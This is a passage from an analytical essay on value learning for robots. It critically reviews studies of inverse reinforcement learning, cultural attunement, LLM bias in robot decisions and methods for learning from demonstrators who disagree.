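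These recordings show very little moral conduct. People fold shirts, sort cutlery and put cups on saucers, and a Micro1 executive told Yang that the company hadn't "even gotten to human interactions". So it is too early to say which cultures will supply large numbers of moral demonstrations. But the higher price of American video suggests that suppliers will record where their customers live.

### Robots that get their norms from language models

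Some robots already get social norms from a language model that decides what they should do. Such models learn mainly from text, not by IRL from recorded conduct, so they are only indirect evidence about learning from exemplars. But they show what can happen when people use one trained system in many places.

Ng and Kasneci gave four models the role of a robot that had to choose which party to help first. A therapy robot, for example, chose between a chief executive and a homeless patient, and a hotel robot between three guests and one wheelchair user. The researchers posed nine dilemmas in the languages of the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, using four prompt styles, and collected 57,600 decisions. They checked whether the countries ranked in the same order by a model's choices as by the Moral Machine answers.

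The four models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, mostly did not track the differences between cultures. They did so nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese, and even the Western results depended heavily on rigid defaults. Models often helped the larger group whatever the country, which erased the differences. Asking them to reason first sometimes made the results worse, while prompts with contrasting examples from different cultures helped most consistently. The models were no longer the newest when the study appeared. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that a preference about whom a car should kill may be a poor guide to whom a robot should help, and they stress that there is no universal right answer to compare with.

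Differences between groups within one country matter too. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 3,157 descriptions of street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross and added a detail about who the pedestrian was. The small model Qwen-3 stopped for 92 per cent of pedestrians whose gender was not given, 61 per cent of those described as female and 10 per cent of those described as paralysed.

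The title suggests that the models got this from human drivers, but the experiment doesn't establish where it came from. The pattern varied from model to model. Mistral stopped slightly more often for women than for men, and GPT-4o's differences were mostly too small to be significant. A model might also have taken "paralysed" to mean that the person wasn't about to step into the road. The results do show that a system can treat groups differently without anyone intending it, and that nobody will find out unless they test for it.

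### Customs and requirements

The weights that IRL infers don't show whether a behavior is a duty or a custom. Suppose a nurse never wakes a patient and always attends to the oldest visitor first. IRL will infer that both matter to her, but not that one might be a duty and the other a custom. The size of the weights doesn't distinguish them either, since people go to great trouble over customs and sometimes neglect their duties.

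Labelled recordings from several communities would show which norms are local. A program could find, for example, that the weight on waking patients is about the same everywhere, while the weight on age varies. The comparison would not show which norms are morally required, because people everywhere can share a prejudice. In every country ranked in Ng and Kasneci's data, respondents leaned towards sparing people of higher status.

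The claim that IRL cannot separate customs from requirements is therefore true, but the conclusion about imposing customs holds only if someone moves the robot from one community to another without retraining it. Berberich and Diepold treat this as distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which people use it. They note that actions one culture considers morally correct may be unacceptable in another.

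This suggests remedying the bias by having the robot learn from the community where it will work. The result is *cultural attunement*. An attuned robot can use the same algorithm as a biased one, and might even learn the same weights. It differs because people chose the community deliberately, told users about the choice, and didn't send the robot elsewhere as though its norms were universal. An experiment on altruism with Latino and White American participants tested whether IRL can pick up such cultural differences.

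Attunement doesn't remove every kind of bias. If designers include no feature for prayer, the learning algorithm will misinterpret local recordings just as it did foreign ones. Attunement also doesn't settle who belongs to the community or who may speak for it.

### Voting for exemplars

Berberich and Diepold's idea that each cultural zone should vote for its own exemplars is attractive. The choice would be public and open to argument, and the robot's makers would no longer decide for everyone. A community could also choose people who are better than its average member. Many people whom later generations admire broke with the customs around them, and a robot that learned from one of them would learn some of that dissent too.

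Cultural zones are hard to define, though. The Moral Machine clusters would make strange constituencies, because Japan would share its exemplars with Saudi Arabia, and France with Latin America, while Spain would vote with the Western cluster. Countries are more practical, but some have no free elections, and their governments would pick the exemplars.

Minorities face a more basic problem. If 70 per cent of voters choose one exemplar and 30 per cent another, a robot trained on the winner acts as the minority's exemplar would only where the two exemplars agree. A zone could elect several exemplars in proportion to their votes, but engineers would then need a method for combining conflicting values.

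How serious this is depends on how deeply people within a zone disagree. Awad and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that dividing the 492,921 respondents who answered questions about themselves by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences. But that list doesn't include ethnicity or migration, and agreement about road emergencies may not extend to hospital visits.

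The scheme works badly for migrants. The Moral Machine assigned people to countries by their location, so a nurse who had moved from Manila to Munich counted as German. In an election for exemplars, she might have no vote at all. It would be dangerous for a robot to adapt to her by guessing her background from her face or accent. Yoldas and colleagues also asked models to guess the religion and ethnicity of pedestrians in photographs, and found that the decision to stop often varied with the guess. A robot should instead ask a patient whether she would like her family present.

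The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Berberich and Diepold's plan to record a crowd of volunteers instead of famous exemplars. It isn't clear what people in the zone would then vote on, unless they chose among the volunteers, whom they would first have to get to know.

### When the local norm is unjust

In the Moral Machine data, respondents from countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing people of high status. A therapy robot perfectly attuned to such a country would be more willing to treat a chief executive before a homeless patient. Whether that would be a success depends on what one thinks moral norms are.

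For a *relativist*, an act is right or wrong only by the norms of some culture, so there is no higher standard for judging those norms. This position addresses the worry that outsiders mistake their own habits for morality. Relativists can also condemn more than people tend to assume. Yoldas and colleagues cite American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32 per cent longer than White ones for drivers to let them cross. Most of those drivers would probably say that race shouldn't matter, so a relativist can say that they break their own culture's norms and that a robot trained on their conduct would learn the wrong thing. But where people sincerely endorse treating the rich first, a relativist has no grounds to object, even if the homeless patient may well have some.

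*Universalists* hold that some requirements apply to everyone, whatever the local custom. They can justify protecting the homeless patient and explain why the thief in ShopWorld is a bad teacher even in a town of thieves. Their difficulty is deciding which requirements are universal. Worldwide agreement is not enough to settle this. The preference for sparing the young was among the strongest in the experiment, but the rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017 prohibit distinctions based on age or other personal features. A list written by a few experts might just be another set of local norms.

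A *pluralist* thinks there are several reasonable ways to balance real values, and also some unreasonable ones. This view fits the evidence best, since preferences mostly had the same direction across countries and differed in strength. It also suggests a design in which communities could share a list of features while each community's robots learned their own weights, and fixed constraints ruled out certain conduct however often the demonstrators engaged in it. One community's robot might let an older visitor go first and another's might not, but neither could ration therapy by wealth. Ng and Kasneci similarly want cultural tests to operate alongside constraints based on rights. Someone still has to decide where reasonable variation ends, and pluralists disagree about that, but agreeing on a short list of prohibitions is easier than agreeing on every weight.

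### Can the majority correct the individual?

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reply directly to Arnold and colleagues. They assume that most people follow a shared ethical code most of the time, whatever they are doing. If so, a robot could learn from a large crowd, and the few thieves in it would have little effect on what the robot learned.

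Their method, *ethics shaping*, leaves the designer's reward for the task in place and adds a correction:

1. Collect records of people pursuing all sorts of goals, and combine them into a "human policy" that estimates how likely each action is to be the right one in each state.
2. Compare it with the robot's current policy.
3. If the robot favours an action more than people do, and people almost never take it, subtract a penalty.
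4. If the robot favours an action less than people do, and people nearly always take it, add a bonus.
5. Otherwise change nothing.

The size of the correction depends on how far apart the two policies are. In one test, a robot had to cross a room of 100 squares to fetch milk. Sixteen babies were on the floor, five of them crying, and the task reward did not depend on how the robot treated them. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to go round the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones. It comforted more of them than the "humans" did, because it planned its whole route while they responded only to babies beside them. In two driving tests, the robot hit fewer injured cats and rescued more confused elderly people, with little change in the number of collisions.

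Wu and Lin generated the human data with a program rather than collecting it from people. The program moved at random but obeyed ethical rules, which it followed 95 per cent of the time in the milk test. The experiments therefore show that the method can pass on a shared ethical code when one exists, but they don't test whether people share one.

The assumption is plausible for the cases Wu and Lin have in mind, such as helping the injured. It also works for ShopWorld if most shoppers pay. But pooling many people's behavior corrects only for wrongs they commit independently. If drivers share a tendency to make Black pedestrians wait, recording more drivers will only measure that tendency more precisely.

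The formula for the human policy worsens cultural bias by exaggerating small majorities. It assumes that each state has exactly one right action and treats every recorded choice as evidence of which action that is. With two possible actions and Wu and Lin's setting of 0.95 for confidence in people's choices, each additional choice of an action multiplies the odds that it is right by 19. If 51 people choose one action and 49 choose the other, the odds in favour of the first are 19², or 361 to 1. A custom followed by nearly half the population therefore gets a probability of about 0.3 per cent, low enough to count as unethical under all but the lowest thresholds.

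Suppose that drivers stopped for 60 out of 100 White pedestrians and 45 out of 100 Black pedestrians, and that the robot's state recorded race. The formula would rate stopping as almost certainly right for White pedestrians and almost certainly wrong for Black pedestrians, so a robot that stopped for everyone would incur a penalty. If the state left race out, the pooled votes would favour stopping for everyone. But a robot that learns from camera images may learn to distinguish pedestrians by race even if nobody lists it as a feature.

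This method also handles exemplars badly. If eight of ten nurses take the short route and wake the patient, the odds against the long route are 19⁶, or about 47 million to one. The robot would then receive a penalty for copying the two nurses who let the patient sleep.

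## An experiment on learning altruism from two cultural groups

Wu and Lin tested ethics shaping on "human" data generated by a program. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded 300 real people to test whether IRL could detect a difference in generosity between two groups of Americans, and whether a learner could then apply what it had learned to a new problem. The learners were characters in a video game, not physical robots.

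The idea for the experiment came from child development. One of the researchers, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, had found that children as young as 19 months show signs of altruism, and that cultural background and parents' beliefs affect it. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025) reports that Meltzoff wondered whether a machine could learn values as a child does, by observing people and interacting with them.

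### The onion game

The researchers recruited 190 adults who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, all living in the United States. They expected the Latino players to share more, because earlier research had described Latino Americans as more concerned with group harmony and other people's welfare, and White Americans as more concerned with autonomy and personal achievement.

Each participant played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial game about running a kitchen. Two chefs work in separate halves of the kitchen and keep separate scores. A chef earns 10 points by putting three onions in a pot, collecting the soup in a bowl and delivering it. The chef on the left has onions close by, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef can help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this takes time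 away from making soup, and a round lasts only 60 seconds.

There were three rounds:

- **Round 1.** The participant played on the left. On the right was a bot, which the participant took for another player. Whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed, an exclamation mark appeared there as a call for help.
- **Round 2.** They swapped sides. For half the participants, chosen at random, the bot now shared onions. For the other half it never did.
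- **Round 3.** The participant returned to the left, as in Round 1.

In Round 1, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. A gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments.

The groups overlapped heavily, though. The standard deviations (0.28 and 0.21) were larger than the averages, and the published test statistic (F = 11.81) implies that group membership accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between players. Knowing a player's group would therefore hardly help predict how many onions that player gave away.

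### From recordings to a reward

Oliveira and colleagues trained their learners on Round 1 only. They cut the recordings into short traces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it on the bridge to share it or in the pot to cook it. This gave 2,958 traces, of which 476 ended at the bridge. The four training sets were the Latino players' traces, the White players' traces, the traces that ended in sharing and those that ended in cooking. The last two produced a fully altruistic learner and a non-altruistic one for comparison.

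These counts are hard to reconcile with the reported averages. The other 2,482 onions would make at most 827 soups, so the players shared about 0.58 onions per soup overall, well above either group's average. Players who shared onions but delivered no soup might explain part of the difference, since an average per soup can't include them, but the researchers don't discuss the discrepancy.

The learner described each moment of play by 18 numerical features, which the researchers chose by hand and adjusted based on training results. Fourteen describe the chef's position and direction. The other four record whether there is an onion on the bridge, in the pot, in the chef's hands or in the other chef's hands. No feature records the bot's calls for help, so the learner could not tell a player who answered requests from one who shared unasked.

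The algorithm was a version of maximum-entropy IRL that used a small neural network instead of a weighted sum of features. It adjusted the network until the learner visited each state about as often as the human players did.

Each training set produced one reward function. Both groups' functions gave a high value to onions in the pot, which is how players score. The Latino group's function gave a higher value than the White group's to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef holding an onion.

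The researchers consider this kind of inspection an advantage of IRL over large black-box models. The advantage is smaller here than it would be with a plain list of weights, because the network has a hidden layer of 200 units. The value of one feature can therefore depend on all the others, and a single number per feature only summarises what the network does.

### The sharing ratio

To compare the learners, Oliveira and colleagues took paths to the bridge and paths to the pot from the players' recordings. They calculated the reward that each learned function gave at every step, rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1, and averaged it over the path. For a path τ with n steps:

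ART(τ) = [ Σ norm(r(t)) ] / n

The *sharing ratio* is this average for the sharing path divided by the average for the cooking path. If the sharing path averages 0.4 and the cooking path averages 0.8, the ratio is 0.5.

The fully altruistic learner had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained learner, the White-trained learner and the non-altruistic one. Even the non-altruistic learner scored above zero, because the two kinds of path share some rewarded features, such as holding an onion.

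The ratio compares learned rewards and does not count acts of sharing. According to the researchers, a learner with a higher ratio behaves more altruistically, but this doesn't follow. Suppose two learners have ratios of 0.5 and 0.6 and the two paths are equally long. If each learner takes the path with the higher total reward, both will cook every onion. The University of Washington claims in a news release that the Latino-trained agent "gave away more onions than the other agent". The published results for the cooking game contain no such count, only the ratios and two sample runs, one in which the Latino-trained learner shares an onion and one in which the White-trained learner cooks.

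It is also unclear how stable the ratios are. Splitting one group's players at random and training a learner on each half would have shown how much the ratios differ within a group. Without this check, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between the learners comes from the groups and how much from chance variation in training.

### Six new kitchens

The researchers then moved the players, the onion store and the counters to make six new kitchens, and applied the same reward functions without retraining. They call this *first-order generalisation*. Sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking it in three of the kitchens, more in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino-trained learner had the higher sharing ratio in all six.

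The test could have failed because most of the features describe position, and a network can give odd rewards to positions it has rarely seen. Those rewards might have hidden the difference between the groups. But a reward function that puts extra value on an onion on the bridge will probably do so wherever the bridge is. The difference in rewards persisted when the distances changed, but it is unknown whether the learners behaved as people would, because no participants played in the new kitchens.

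### Keep or donate

The more ambitious test, which the researchers call *second-order generalisation*, replaced the kitchen with a choice about money. At each of 100 steps, the learner could keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents had an expense of one unit at most steps and two units at the rest. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the learner received a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the other agent received 2. On average, the learner earns about 1.25 units a step and spends 1.2, so it has little to spare. The other agent earns about 0.25 and has the same expenses, so without donations it is nearly always broke.

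A reward for onions has to be translated before it can apply in this setting, and Oliveira and colleagues did this by hand. They treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource", then carried over the learned values. Every learner received a reward of 1 for having money. The reward for the other agent having money was 0 for the non-altruistic learner, 0.08 for the White-trained one, 0.27 for the Latino-trained one and 1 for the fully altruistic one. The researchers also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money, and each learner learned a policy by trial and error over 100,000 practice episodes.

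The Latino-trained learner donated more often than the White-trained one, and still did when the researchers doubled the episode length or changed the odds of a large expense. Both learners tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

Once the researchers had fixed the translation, the test could reveal little more. The two learners faced the same problem and differed only in the weight they put on the other agent having money. A learner with a higher weight will, if it plans well, keep that agent in funds for at least as much of the time. Guessed weights of 0.08 and 0.27 would have given the same result without any recordings of players. Even the sensible timing of the donations depends heavily on the set-up. Having one unit is worth as much as having fifteen, so spare money is useful only as insurance.

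The translation is open to question. The original features included "agent has onion", which seems to match "I have the resource" more closely than "onions in pot" does. The right-hand chef could also be holding an onion from its own store, so the value of "other agent has onion" doesn't measure only giving. A different translation would have given different numbers. The researchers acknowledge that hand-made features can introduce bias and leave learning such features from data to future work.

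So the test shows that someone can reuse a learned reward in a new task by supplying the link between the tasks, which is impossible with a policy that only maps kitchen positions to movements. It doesn't show that a learner can find the link, or that the link is right. Oliveira and colleagues point out that nobody has checked whether Latino and White people differ in the donation game. They cite a study of Maasai men in East Africa, who played an economic game about trust differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to rank the values behind their answers to everyday dilemmas, and found that even within one culture the rankings differed more between topics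 than within a topic.

### How much of the difference is cultural?

*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the article, argued that an AI agent should learn the moral, ethical and cultural codes of the community it works in. This requires the agent to identify what belongs to the community's culture, but the two groups in the onion game also differed in ways other than culture.

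One of these differences was gender. Men made up 48 per cent of the Latino players but only 22 per cent of the White players. In the article's supplement, Oliveira and colleagues report that men shared about 10 per cent more than women in Round 1, an effect they describe as twice the size of the one between the cultural groups. If "10 per cent" means 0.10 onions per soup, which is unclear from the supplement, the higher proportion of men among the Latino players would account for about 0.026 of the 0.10 gap between the groups, or roughly a quarter.

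The groups still differed significantly when the researchers controlled for age, gender and politics in their statistics on the players, but they describe no such correction to the training data. The "Latino" learner was trained on a group with more than twice the proportion of men as the other group, so some of what it learned may be a difference between men and women. The researchers could have used the same method to train a "male" learner and a "female" one, and perhaps found a larger gap.

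Differences within groups are a general problem for cultural attunement. Yao and colleagues compared value surveys and found an average distance of 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. A learner trained on whichever members of a community happen to sign up could easily miss the community's values by almost as much as if it had learned from another culture.

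Calling the behaviour "altruism" also assumes a motive that the recordings don't show. A player might share because the other chef's position is unfair, because the bot asked, or because using the bridge is more fun than making soup. Participants received a flat payment however many soups they delivered, so sharing lost them points but no money. The researchers accept that the difference between the groups might have been larger or smaller if money had been at stake. They also didn't ask players about their beliefs or intentions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that rewards learned from people are generally not tied to particular human values, and the experiment's researchers made that link themselves by naming the behaviour altruism.

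Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out what it would take to separate these motives. In their model of a two-player game, the reward a player acts on is

R₁ = r₁ + λr₂

where r₁ is what the player wants for its own sake, r₂ is what the partner wants, and λ is the player's level of altruism. At λ = 1 the player cares equally about both, at 0 it ignores the partner, and at −1 it wants to harm the partner as much as to benefit itself. If a chef keeps passing onions to the same partner, λ may be high, or r₁ may include a liking for passing onions. Watching the chef with a different partner, who wants something else, can tell these apart. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that seeing each player in two sufficiently different groups is enough to identify λ exactly, assuming that the players know each other's wants and have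 settled into a stable way of playing together.

Every participant in the onion game played Round 1 with a bot that ran the same program. On this analysis, the recordings can't show whether participants cared about the other chef or just liked using the bridge. The difference would matter once a learner worked with someone who didn't want an onion.

### What a minute of help changed

Players whose partner had shared onions with them in Round 2 roughly doubled their own sharing in Round 3, while those whose partner had not helped shared about as much as before. Both groups had just spent a round on the disadvantaged side, so experiencing the disadvantage was not enough to make people more generous. Receiving help led to the increase, although some players may have shared more because they had learned from the bot what the bridge was for.

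A minute of help about doubled sharing, an effect at least as large as the difference between the groups. The Latino players shared about 1.7 times as much as the White players in Round 1, but by Round 3 this difference was no longer statistically significant.

A learner trained on Round 1 cannot reproduce any of this, because its reward depends on where the onions are now. It would share at the same rate with a partner who had just helped it and with one who had refused. As with the earlier missing-history problem, this could in principle be fixed by adding a feature for help received and training on all three rounds. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume a fixed level of altruism and leave altruism that depends on past events to future work. For many people, returning favours is a large part of generosity, and cultures may differ as much in when they expect a favour to be returned as in how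 freely people give.

### A group average instead of an exemplar

The researchers pooled the traces of everyone in a group, whether they had shared many onions or none, so no player served as an ethical exemplar. The learner acquired a level of sharing close to the group's average. Because each trace counted equally, fast players influenced the result more than slow ones. The average may not describe any actual player, and no one had judged it to be the right amount to share.

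The fully altruistic learner was the closest thing to an exemplar, since its training set contained only acts of sharing. But those acts came from many people, some of whom may have shared once and then ignored the other chef. A learner that gives away every onion also never makes any soup, so it lacks the judgment about when and how much to give that Aristotle would have looked for in a generous person. The researchers could have tested learning from exemplars by asking players to watch recordings of one another and choose those who had treated their partners well, then training a learner on the chosen players.

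Oliveira and colleagues warn that a system that learns a group's average behavior could also pick up stereotypes and discrimination if these are common in the group. They suggest filtering both what it learns from and what it does. They also worry that someone could use the method to build a machine that imitates a person's cultural identity to win that person's trust.

The researchers present the work as a proof of concept, limited to two groups and one kind of behaviour in a simple game. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, was more hopeful in the University of Washington's press release, where he suggested that companies could tune a model to a culture's values before using it in that culture. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a replication or detailed critique of the experiment, although its code and data are public.

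### Would copying have worked as well?

The researchers concede that a simpler learner that copied each group's actions directly would also have reproduced the group's average behaviour. They prefer IRL because a reward based on features can apply wherever those features recur, and perhaps in more abstract form elsewhere. The argument is sound in principle, but they didn't test a copying learner in the new kitchens, so we can't tell from the experiment how much IRL improves on copying there.

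Villin and Dimitrakakis did make such a comparison, with simulated chefs in a kitchen also based on *Overcooked*. They recorded three slightly antisocial chefs working in pairs and used the recordings to build a partner that could be set to any level of altruism. They then compared this partner with an ideal one that knew the chefs' true rewards. They measured how far the partner's choices were from the ideal partner's, and how far its human-like teammate's results were from what the ideal partner would have achieved.

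| Learner | Error in the partner's choices | Error in the teammate's results |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, recordings of all three pairs | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| IRL, recordings of one pair | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| Copying | 0.188 | 0.548 |

IRL was far better than copying on both measures when it had recordings of all three pairs. With only one pair, it was still better than copying for the teammate, but its choices were further from the ideal partner's. Another IRL method, which also learned from one pair, produced partners that did no more for their teammates when the researchers increased the altruism, and sometimes did less. The advantage of inferring a reward therefore depended on recordings of the same chefs with different partners, which Round 1 of the onion game doesn't provide.

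## Learning from demonstrators who disagree

Suppose a hospital ward has two nurses, Ruth and Daniel, whom all their colleagues admire. When a family arrives after visiting hours, Ruth lets them in and Daniel asks them to come back in the morning. A robot that has learned from recordings of both nurses has to do something when the next family arrives, and the right way to learn depends on why the nurses differ. There are at least three possible reasons:

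- They share the same values but apply them imperfectly. Ruth is slightly too soft on visitors and Daniel slightly too strict. The robot should look for the values behind both nurses' conduct.
- They care about the same things in different amounts. Both want patients to have company and rest, but Ruth puts more weight on company. The robot should learn two sets of weights, and somebody has to decide how to combine them.
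- They understand a value differently. Both put the patient's dignity first, but to Ruth dignity means having one's family near, and to Daniel it means not being seen in a bad state. The robot has to learn what each nurse means by dignity before it can compare how much they care about it.

### Errors around shared values

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, worked out what a robot can learn if the differences are only errors. They assume a shared set of weights w*, and suppose that teacher i acts on

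wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

where ηᵢ is a random error, drawn separately for each teacher. Each teacher acts perfectly by their own slightly wrong weights, and the robot sees one recording of each. It has to find a policy that scores well under w*, which may not match anyone's conduct exactly.

They support this assumption with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. Fluent speakers of a language share its grammar but make mistakes when they are tired or distracted. Rawls suggested that people also share a moral grammar, which they follow imperfectly.

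Their main result concerns learners that match feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum-entropy IRL do. The argument runs as follows:

1. Imagine a robot that picks one teacher at random at the start of each run and acts exactly as that teacher would. With enough teachers, the average features in the recordings will be close to this robot's.
2. As Abbeel and Ng showed, policies with the same average features have the same score, whatever the weights are.
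3. A learner that matches the recordings will therefore score about as well under w* as the robot that picks teachers at random, although it never finds out what w* is.
4. If the teachers' errors are small, picking teachers at random is nearly as good as following the best policy.

With two features and a discount factor of 0.9, no score can exceed about 14, and the formula requires about 53,000 teachers to ensure, with 95 per cent confidence, that the learner scores within 1 point of random picking. This is a worst-case figure, but a hospital ward might have only 30 nurses to learn from. Even with unlimited teachers, the learner can fall short of the best policy, because the average of many imperfect teachers is still imperfect.

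We can see this gap on the ward by giving the nurses a third option, letting one relative sit quietly with the patient:

| Option | Company | Rest | Score if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole family stays | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| One relative stays | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone goes home | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Suppose the shared weights are 1 for company and 1 for rest, so that letting one relative stay is best. If each nurse's weights vary around these with a standard deviation of 1, only about 22 per cent of nurses will choose that option. The others favour company or rest strongly enough to let everyone in or send everyone home. A learner that matched the nurses' averages would score about 1.6, and one that copied the most common choice would never let one relative stay.

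Noothigattu and colleagues used options of this form to test a method that searches for the shared weights that would produce the observed split in the teachers' choices, then picks the best option under those weights. With 500 simulated teachers, it found the right option every time unless that option's advantage was very small or the errors were very large. It often succeeded where the most common choice was wrong. The method handles only single decisions, and it must be given the statistical form of the errors.

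They also proved that no method can always do better than picking a teacher at random. In their example, the teachers split evenly among three options, and two different sets of shared weights would produce that split. The first option is best under one set and the second option is best under the other, so even an infinite number of teachers could not show which set is right.

The robot also learns any bias that its teachers share. If a staff shortage has made every nurse too strict, the robot will learn to be too strict. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that teachers whose values do not centre on a reasonable moral system may teach undesirable behaviour, and that people need to choose teachers carefully.

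A designer can't tell from recordings alone whether Ruth and Daniel are making errors, because two nurses who miss the right balance can produce the same recordings as two who weigh things differently. A designer who treats the difference as noise is assuming there is one right balance, which is a moral judgement.

### Different weights on the same values

If Ruth and Daniel simply weigh things differently, somebody has to decide between them. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, proposed a method that puts this decision to a person as a series of questions. The name is short for multi-objective reinforced active learning, and the method works as follows:

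1. The program learns a separate reward from each demonstrator. It uses *adversarial IRL*, in which one neural network learns to tell the demonstrator's recordings from a learner's attempts, while the learner tries to make its attempts indistinguishable from the recordings. The reward comes from the network that does the telling apart.
2. It divides each reward by the score that a learner trained on that reward alone achieves, so that no reward dominates just because its numbers are larger.
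3. It combines the rewards in a weighted sum. At the start it treats all weights within a fixed range as equally likely, but rules out negative ones.
4. It trains the robot on the average of the weights it considers likely.
5. It shows a person two of the robot's runs and asks which is better, choosing a pair for which either answer would be informative.
6. It updates the probabilities of the weights to fit the answer, and returns to step 4.

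For step 6, the program needs to know how probable each answer would be under given weights. It uses the formula

P(A preferred to B) = exp(w · r(A)) / [exp(w · r(A)) + exp(w · r(B))]

where r(A) lists the scores of run A under each demonstrator's reward. Suppose run A scores 3 by Ruth's reward and 1 by Daniel's, while run B scores 1 and 2. With weights of 0.8 for Ruth and 0.2 for Daniel, the person would prefer run A with a probability of 80 per cent. With the weights reversed, the probability is 40 per cent. If the person does prefer run A, the weights that favour Ruth become twice as likely, relative to those that favour Daniel, as they were before.

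Peschl and colleagues first tested the method with one demonstrator and a task that could conflict with the demonstrator's conduct. In this *Emergency* simulation, six people were lost in a small burning room, and the robot had 75 steps. The task reward counted time spent at a fire extinguisher but ignored the people. The robot learned to value helping them by using 50 recordings of a program that saved as many as it could. A simulated judge then answered 25 questions about which of two runs was better, always choosing the one that saved more people and using time at the extinguisher to break ties.

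The robot saved 5.76 of the six people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. A rival method that learned only from such comparisons saved 5.62 people but spent just 12 steps there, even with 1,000 questions. The rival method could not use the recordings or the task reward, so the difference in results mainly shows how much they help.

In the *Delivery* simulation, one demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned dirty floor tiles, while both avoided breaking vases. The robot also had packages to deliver, and its 50 steps were too few to do everything. The researchers repeated the training with judges who wanted deliveries, help and cleaning in different proportions. After its judge had answered 25 questions, the robot usually came close to the proportions the judge wanted. But in a version with 50 questions, the error rose sharply when the judge was careless enough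 to answer one in ten at random.

None of these judges took vases into account, but the robot could still learn from the recordings to avoid breaking them. It broke more vases when the judge cared most about deliveries, because the hand-written reward for deliveries ignored vases. The researchers then removed that reward and used a judge who always preferred the run with more broken vases. The robot still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both demonstrators' rewards discouraged breaking them and the program could not give either reward a negative weight.

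This protects whatever the exemplars agree on, which is valuable if they agree for good reasons, but it would also protect a shared fault. If Ruth and Daniel both made patients without relatives wait longer, a judge who objected could not correct the robot's behaviour by adjusting the weights. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that the protection works only if every learned reward leads to safe behaviour.

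All the demonstrators and judges in these tests were programs. MORAL also requires each recording to be labelled with who made it, and the researchers accept that learning a separate reward for every person may not be feasible with large collections.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, describe a program that sorts a mixed set of unlabelled recordings into groups with similar preferences and looks for prohibitions that every group obeys. It treats a place as off limits if assuming the place is banned makes the recordings noticeably more probable, as happens when an attractive route goes through it and nobody takes that route.

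In their test, one walker liked grass and another liked rocks, and neither could enter water. From 20 recordings, the program correctly learned that water was forbidden, but it also banned several ordinary squares that neither walker had visited. On the ward, such a program might separate a rule that both nurses follow, such as never leaving drugs unattended, from their different attitudes to visitors. But it might also ban the robot from a storeroom because neither nurse had needed anything from it.

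### Different understandings of a value

MORAL learns one reward for each demonstrator but doesn't identify the values that make it up. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues developed a method that learns named values separately from the weight each person gives them. They call what a value means in a particular setting its *grounding*.

The program learns the grounding from comparisons in which people rate how much better one course of action serves a value than another. Watching people act on the value would not be enough, because someone who always chooses option A over B and C gives no evidence about which of B and C is better. If A were unavailable, a robot would need to know this. The program uses IRL only afterwards, to infer the weights.

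The method allows a less important value to determine a choice. In one example, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The totals are 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the city and 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway even though it is slower.

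The firefighter simulation involved two values that can conflict. Professionalism meant following good practice, and proximity meant saving lives above all else, even at serious risk to the firefighter. The learned grounding ranked pairs of action sequences in the same order as the true one in over 98 per cent of cases. The program then estimated the weights that six simulated firefighters gave these values, to within about 0.002 of the true weights. However, it had each firefighter's complete policy, which no hospital could provide for a nurse.

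In the route-choice simulation, the program learned the grounding almost perfectly but sometimes got the weights wrong. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The program inferred weights of about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The inferred weights led to the same routes as the driver's own and correctly predicted 95 per cent of the driver's preferences between randomly chosen pairs of routes.

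The error arose because roads that saved time also tended to save fuel. A driver in a hurry and a driver worried about the climate often choose the same road, so their recordings may not show that they disagree. The same could happen on the ward. If the patients who most need company also sleep well with visitors present, Ruth and Daniel will both let families in, and the robot will have no evidence that they differ.

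This method doesn't solve the problem of dignity, because it assumes that everyone understands the values in much the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. They accept that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

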